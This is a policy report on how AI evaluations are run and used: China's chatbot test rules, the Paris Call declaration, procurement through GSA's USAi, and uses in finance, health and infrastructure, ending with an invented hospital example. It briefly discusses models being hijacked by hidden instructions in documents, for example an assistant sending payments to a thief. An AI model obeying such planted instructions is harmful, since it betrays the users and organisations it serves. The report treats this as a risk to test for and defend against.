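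The Australian government based its February 2025 DeepSeek ban on an analysis of threats and risks, not on a model evaluation. It was worried about how much data DeepSeek's products collected and whether a foreign government could demand that data.

### China's tests before launch

China requires tests before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and regulators use the results to help decide whether to allow it. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment, and its provider to file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

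The company does the first round of testing or hires another organisation to do it. TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in 2024, set the pass marks until a national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced it in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business secrets and infringements of personal rights.

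| Questions in the 2024 document | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a bank covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Because of the last row, a chatbot that refuses everything would fail, though it would not fail AILuminate. The questions a chatbot must answer include some on China's history, political system and culture, so a company cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

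The company submits its assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials review the material and can test the chatbot with their own questions. Unlike a developer that receives a bad result from AISI, a Chinese company that fails this review cannot legally launch its chatbot to the public.

Unlike AISI's tests, however, the Chinese tests mostly check what a service tells ordinary users, with heavy emphasis on political content. Repeating the Communist Party narratives that CAISI counted against DeepSeek's models would help a chatbot pass in China. A high pass rate on the Chinese question bank, like a good AILuminate grade, also does not prove that a model can resist jailbreaks.

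The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures regulate the service that people use, so they are poorly suited to controlling what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

China requires tests of chatbot output, but it addresses the dangerous capabilities that most worry AISI mainly through voluntary guidance. Its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research organisations founded in 2025, represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes but does not approve chatbots.

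### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore reasonably claim to have kept this second promise without changing its present arrangements.

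In a stronger passage, the full text of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits all signatories to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and credible independent evaluation. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. This could help smaller countries, which lack the resources to test every model and must now compare reports that use different methods. The declaration sets no date for these commitments.

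The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had ten companies and six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November had nine companies and nine countries. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists.

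*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia are not on the Dutch list either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force. That criticism is fair for the promise on outside testing, which is weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted under the EU's Code of Practice. The declaration may be more useful in countries such as Canada, which has no comparable law.

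### Leverage and depth of access

The AI Office's reported response to OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence that legal powers give a regulator leverage. When the office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, it could demand more and threaten a fine, whereas AISI could only have asked again. China's filing system is stronger evidence of this leverage, because companies have to pass a test before they can open a chatbot to the public. Neither case shows that legal powers have made an advanced model less dangerous.

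The evidence that voluntary testing can be faster and deeper comes mainly from the institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when OpenAI made one fix within a business day. The EU's rules give a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. This protects the developer from an unfair decision, but it is far too long to wait to fix a weakness that attackers could already be using. The AI Office's informal dialogues could work as quickly as the institutes did, though no published example shows one leading to a fix.

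The Commission now has the legal power to demand deeper access than AISI has described receiving, including access to the weights. But testers who receive a model under a legal order may get less help from the developer's staff in using it, especially if a high score could lead to a recall.

Legal powers might not have prevented a gap like AISI's in September 2026 either. The AI Act covers models that a developer puts on the EU market, and Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time. The AI Office would probably have had no stronger claim to access the model than AISI did until Anthropic offered it to customers in the EU.

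## Use of evaluation results in procurement, finance, health and infrastructure

A national institute usually tests a general-purpose model, but a hospital or bank uses a product that a company has built on such a model. The product adds instructions, filters, access to the customer's records, and tools that let the model take actions such as sending an email. Staff also use the product in ways the institute never tested. Some of the institute's findings will still hold, but others will be of very little use in judging how well the product works.

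*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates tests of what an AI system can do from "impact evaluations", which measure a system's effects in real-world use. Apart from uplift studies, most institute tests measure what a system can do. A buyer also needs some evidence of its effects in use.

### Which findings carry over

A finding about the dangerous abilities of an AI model matters even to a hospital that buys no AI, because attackers can choose whichever model suits them. AISI's results for Mythos Preview, for example, gave every hospital a reason to install security fixes faster. Each hospital still needs to find out how well its own network would withstand an attack, though it does not need to repeat AISI's test.

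Weak safeguards in a model concern buyers because products built on it have the same weaknesses unless their makers have added protection. A bank considering an email assistant built on one of the DeepSeek models that CAISI found easy to hijack should ask what the supplier has done to prevent hijacking. The possible damage also depends on the assistant's tools. A hijacked assistant that can only summarise emails could mislead its reader, while one that can make payments could send money to a thief.

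Good results for a model carry over to products built on it less reliably than bad ones, because a product's safety depends on more than the model. The supplier may have trained the model further and weakened its safeguards, or connected it to data that the wrong people can see.

Buyers have to test accuracy, fairness and the effect on staff's work themselves, or pay someone else to do it. NIST points out that the right way to measure part of a system can depend on the context of use.

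| Finding about a model | Meaning for a buyer | What the buyer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model can attack computer networks | Attackers may have this ability, whatever the buyer uses | The buyer's own defences |
| Common jailbreaks get past the safeguards | Products built on the model may have the same weakness | The finished product with its filters |
| Hidden instructions can hijack the model | Any product that reads outside documents may be at risk | What a hijacked product could do with its tools |
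| The model scores well on medical questions | The model has broad medical knowledge | Errors in the buyer's own cases |
| The model treats groups of people alike in a general test | Weak evidence of fairness in this use | Results for each group the buyer serves |

Staffing also affects whether an evaluation result applies outside the trial, because many organisations rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A good result from a trial with careful reviewers would not apply to an office that no longer has them.

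### Federal procurement and USAi

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, launched USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out AI models. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

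On 18 March 2026 CAISI and GSA announced an agreement to improve testing on the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for assessing a system before an agency uses it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA said CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two bodies would also write checklists for other agencies.

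The agreement therefore addressed the right problem, since it covered how agencies use a model as well as the model itself. But GSA gave few details. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a spokesman did not respond to questions about GSA's current evaluation practices, the criteria for the new tests and whether it would publish the results.

USAi is now a paid service, but the promised guidance does not appear to be public. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI news included the March agreement but no later guideline or checklist for USAi. CAISI may have given GSA unpublished help that could benefit agencies on the platform, but a state government or hospital could not copy the method.

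Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee for USAi plus the cost of their own usage. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, makes the case for paying. He said that agencies used to solve the same problems repeatedly in different ways, and that GSA now does most of the "boring work" of acquisition and testing for them.

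Central testing saves effort on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether a common jailbreak works on a model. It cannot show whether the model reads a particular agency's forms correctly, and an agency that thinks GSA has done all the testing may not check this itself.

A new GSA contract clause for AI purchases also gives the government a right to test language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven calendar days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse.

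The seven-day rule addresses a weakness of institute results, which apply only to the version the institute tested. However, the rule works only if the supplier notices the deterioration and considers it serious enough to report, so agencies still need to repeat their own tests.

The bias tests are more controversial. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. This is a problem of construct validity, because nobody can tell whether a test measures something its makers have not defined. An official could also call any unwelcome answer ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than earlier drafts did, because GSA cut it back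 so far.

FedScoop traces the US government-wide ban on Anthropic in 2026, a drastic purchasing decision, to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The ban did not come from a test, and a judge later ruled that the administration's attempts to impose it were unlawful.

### Finance

Banks buy AI products and are also obvious targets for criminals who use AI. The 2026 findings on cyber abilities mainly concern banks as targets. A central bank or supervisor can use these findings without knowing which AI products a bank has bought, by asking each bank how quickly it installs security fixes and when it last staged a mock attack. If criminals can turn a published fix into a working attack within a day, a bank that takes 14 days to install fixes is exposed for about 13 days.

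In the US, the Treasury helps design the classified cyber tests, so its staff may know more about the strongest models than public reports include. But a bank that is not a trusted partner cannot see the threshold or the results, so it has to rely on general advice.

Ordinary banking rules also affect banks' cyber defenses. Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned that rule changes by financial agencies leave banks vulnerable to cyber threats, according to a FedScoop report by Bracken.

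Cyber findings don't help a supervisor judge a bank's own AI. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The bank's data and lending rules largely determine whether the system rejects people from one group more often than equally creditworthy people from other groups, so the supervisor needs evaluation results for that system.

### Health

Medical regulators generally assess a product for the medical purpose its maker claims, so the maker of software that suggests diagnoses needs evidence that the suggestions are reliable for the intended patients. An institute's tests of biological misuse or hacking cannot provide that evidence. Its tests of hijacking could support a review of the product's security, but someone would still have to test the finished product.

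General safety grades cannot fill this gap either. A chatbot with a good AILuminate grade for specialised advice, for example, may still give incorrect medical answers.

Guidance from the institutes reaches health companies. BIVDA, a trade body for the UK diagnostics industry, sent its members a newsletter notice about NIST's report on monitoring AI systems already in use. The report is relevant to these companies because diagnostic products can develop faults after they go on sale. However, the notice is not evidence that any company changed its practice.

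### Infrastructure

Operators of power grids and water systems can follow advice based on an institute's findings. They can also obtain the evaluated model and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. This reveals more than the advice does, because no institute's cyber range exactly copies a real operator's network. Operators chosen as trusted partners can use the model this way before its public release.

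According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA, the US agency that helps operators defend their systems, got full access to the model around 10 June, about nine weeks after Anthropic announced it. The article reports that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. CISA may have had partial access before June, but the delay left it less time to learn how the model could help defenders.

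*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that, as of October, CISA was not part of the government's latest AI security project, a White House task force. This may make it harder to pass findings on to infrastructure operators, because CISA already works with them and a new task force would have to build similar relationships.

A small water company may have nobody who can run an advanced model or repair the faults it finds. Simple instructions, such as the NCSC's December advice to connect fewer systems to the internet, will help such a company more. A large operator that lets AI agents control equipment needs its own test of what a hijacked agent could do to that equipment.

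### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore's assurance pilot began in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The cases covered 10 industries, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The organisers published the results on 29 May 2025.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's strict entry rules. Each product had to contain at least one language model or multimodal model and be in use or about to be. An outside firm had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just check whether the company had followed its procedures.

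The foundation gives two reasons why a good model is not enough. The first is context, since a healthcare product may need a much lower rate of made-up answers than a helpdesk for a company's own staff. The second is complexity, since a product also depends on databases, other software and office procedures, any of which can fail. If a product needs four parts that each work 98% of the time and fail independently, it works only about 92% of the time (0.98⁴).

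The testers' main lessons, such as the poor fit of ready-made test data, are therefore reasons not to reuse an institute's benchmark unchanged. The pilot is weaker evidence of how well products usually perform than of how to test them, because 17 cases are a small sample and organisations that agree to outside testing are probably more careful than average.

One aim was to prepare for a system of accreditation for testing firms. This would help hospitals, for example, which have few ways to judge the quality of the firms they hire. Singapore continued the work with a permanent testing programme, or "sandbox", which opened in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the sandbox uses eleven principles linked to international frameworks, including NIST's.

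Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have also tried a method for outside testing. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and Lai, 2026), they applied it to a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and found problems specific to each system. They call this early evidence because it comes from only two cases and six expert interviews.

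### NIST's tools for buyers and users

NIST produced three documents and programmes in 2026 that could help organisations with this work. The most general is a draft method for designing one's own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages:

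1. *Articulate and organize*: decide what the organisation wants to learn, and plan the evaluation around that.
2. *Define and construct*: choose what to measure and build the tests.
3. *Apply and measure*: run the tests and collect the results.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate*: work out what the results mean for the decision, including what they leave uncertain.

The draft calls the tests and instruments "Events" and "Tools". They produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST also warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. A supplier that tunes its product to a well-known benchmark may raise the score without improving the product for customers.

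Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a fixed list of tests, because organisations can complete a checklist without learning whether they have assessed the right risk. But without a fixed list, a careless organisation can choose easy tests, and two hospitals that design their own may be unable to compare results. Hospitals could make comparison possible by agreeing on a few shared tests and adding their own.

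NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, uses shared tests. According to the programme's road map, an organisation can submit a private dataset and a task, and NIST will measure how well leading models perform the task on that data (NIST, 2026). A group of hospitals could use this to learn which models read its scans best without giving the scans to the developers.

The programme is still small. It started with results from one model on three image tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, with a public leaderboard that shows margins of error, but has not set dates. Even then, the programme will test models without the filters, records and staff that surround them in a hospital.

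The third document, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), covers the period after an organisation starts using a system. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than 10 federal agencies took part in the workshops. Rao and colleagues argue that pre-release tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

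They divide monitoring into six categories and explain why it is difficult. There are few agreed standards for what to measure, and customers often cannot see how a supplier's product works. Detailed records help to explain failures but may contain private information. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employers may not know about.

People's interactions with AI came up more in workshop participants' discussions than in the research papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. The report is more useful as a list of unsolved problems than as a manual. A hospital can use the report's six categories to plan its monitoring, but it has to choose its own measurements and decide which results would make it stop using a product.

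### An invented example: a hospital chooses a note-taking assistant

The hospital, products and figures in this example are invented. The hospital wants an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It is considering two products, A and B, built on different models.

An institute has reported that hidden instructions can easily hijack the model in product A. The assistant will read referral letters from outside the hospital, so the hospital tests whether a letter with hidden instructions can change a note or reveal another patient's data. It also switches off the assistant's ability to send emails, which the doctors do not need. The institute found that B's model is better at hacking, but this matters little to the choice as long as the assistant has no tools for hacking.

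The hospital then tests both products on the same 400 consultations, with the patients' consent. Doctors compare each draft note with the recording and count the notes that contain a serious error, such as a wrong dose.

| Type of consultation | Number | Notes with a serious error, A | Notes with a serious error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an interpreter | 320 | 4 (1.3%) | 16 (5%) |
| With an interpreter | 80 | 8 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
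| All | 400 | 12 (3%) | 20 (5%) |

Product A makes fewer errors than Product B overall, but twice as many when there is an interpreter. At another hospital, where half the consultations need an interpreter, B would be slightly better if these rates held, with an error rate of 5% compared with 5.6% for A. However, the difference between eight errors and four could easily be due to chance, so the hospital should test more consultations with interpreters before it decides.

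The hospital also has to test how well doctors check the drafts. Suppose it chooses product A, which drafts 1,000 notes a day, 30 of them with a serious error. If doctors catch 80% of these errors, six flawed notes a day will enter patients' records. If the doctors are in a hurry and catch only 30%, 21 will. A trial in which doctors have plenty of time would therefore make the product look safer than it would be on a busy ward.

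Once the assistant is in use, the hospital can plan its monitoring around the six categories in NIST AI 800-4.

| Category | What the hospital could monitor |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Serious errors in a random sample of notes |
| Operation | Delays and breakdowns |
| Human factors | How often doctors sign a draft without changing it |
| Security | Hidden instructions in incoming letters |
| Compliance | Whether staff get consent and delete recordings on time |
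| Large-scale impacts | Whether doctors spend the time they save with patients |

The sample of notes has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If an update doubled the error rate from 3% to 6%, a weekly sample of 50 notes would contain about three errors instead of one or two, a difference nobody would notice. In a sample of 500, the number would rise from about 15 to 30. The hospital could also copy GSA's seven-day rule into its contract, but the assistant might draft 7,000 notes before the supplier had to report the change.
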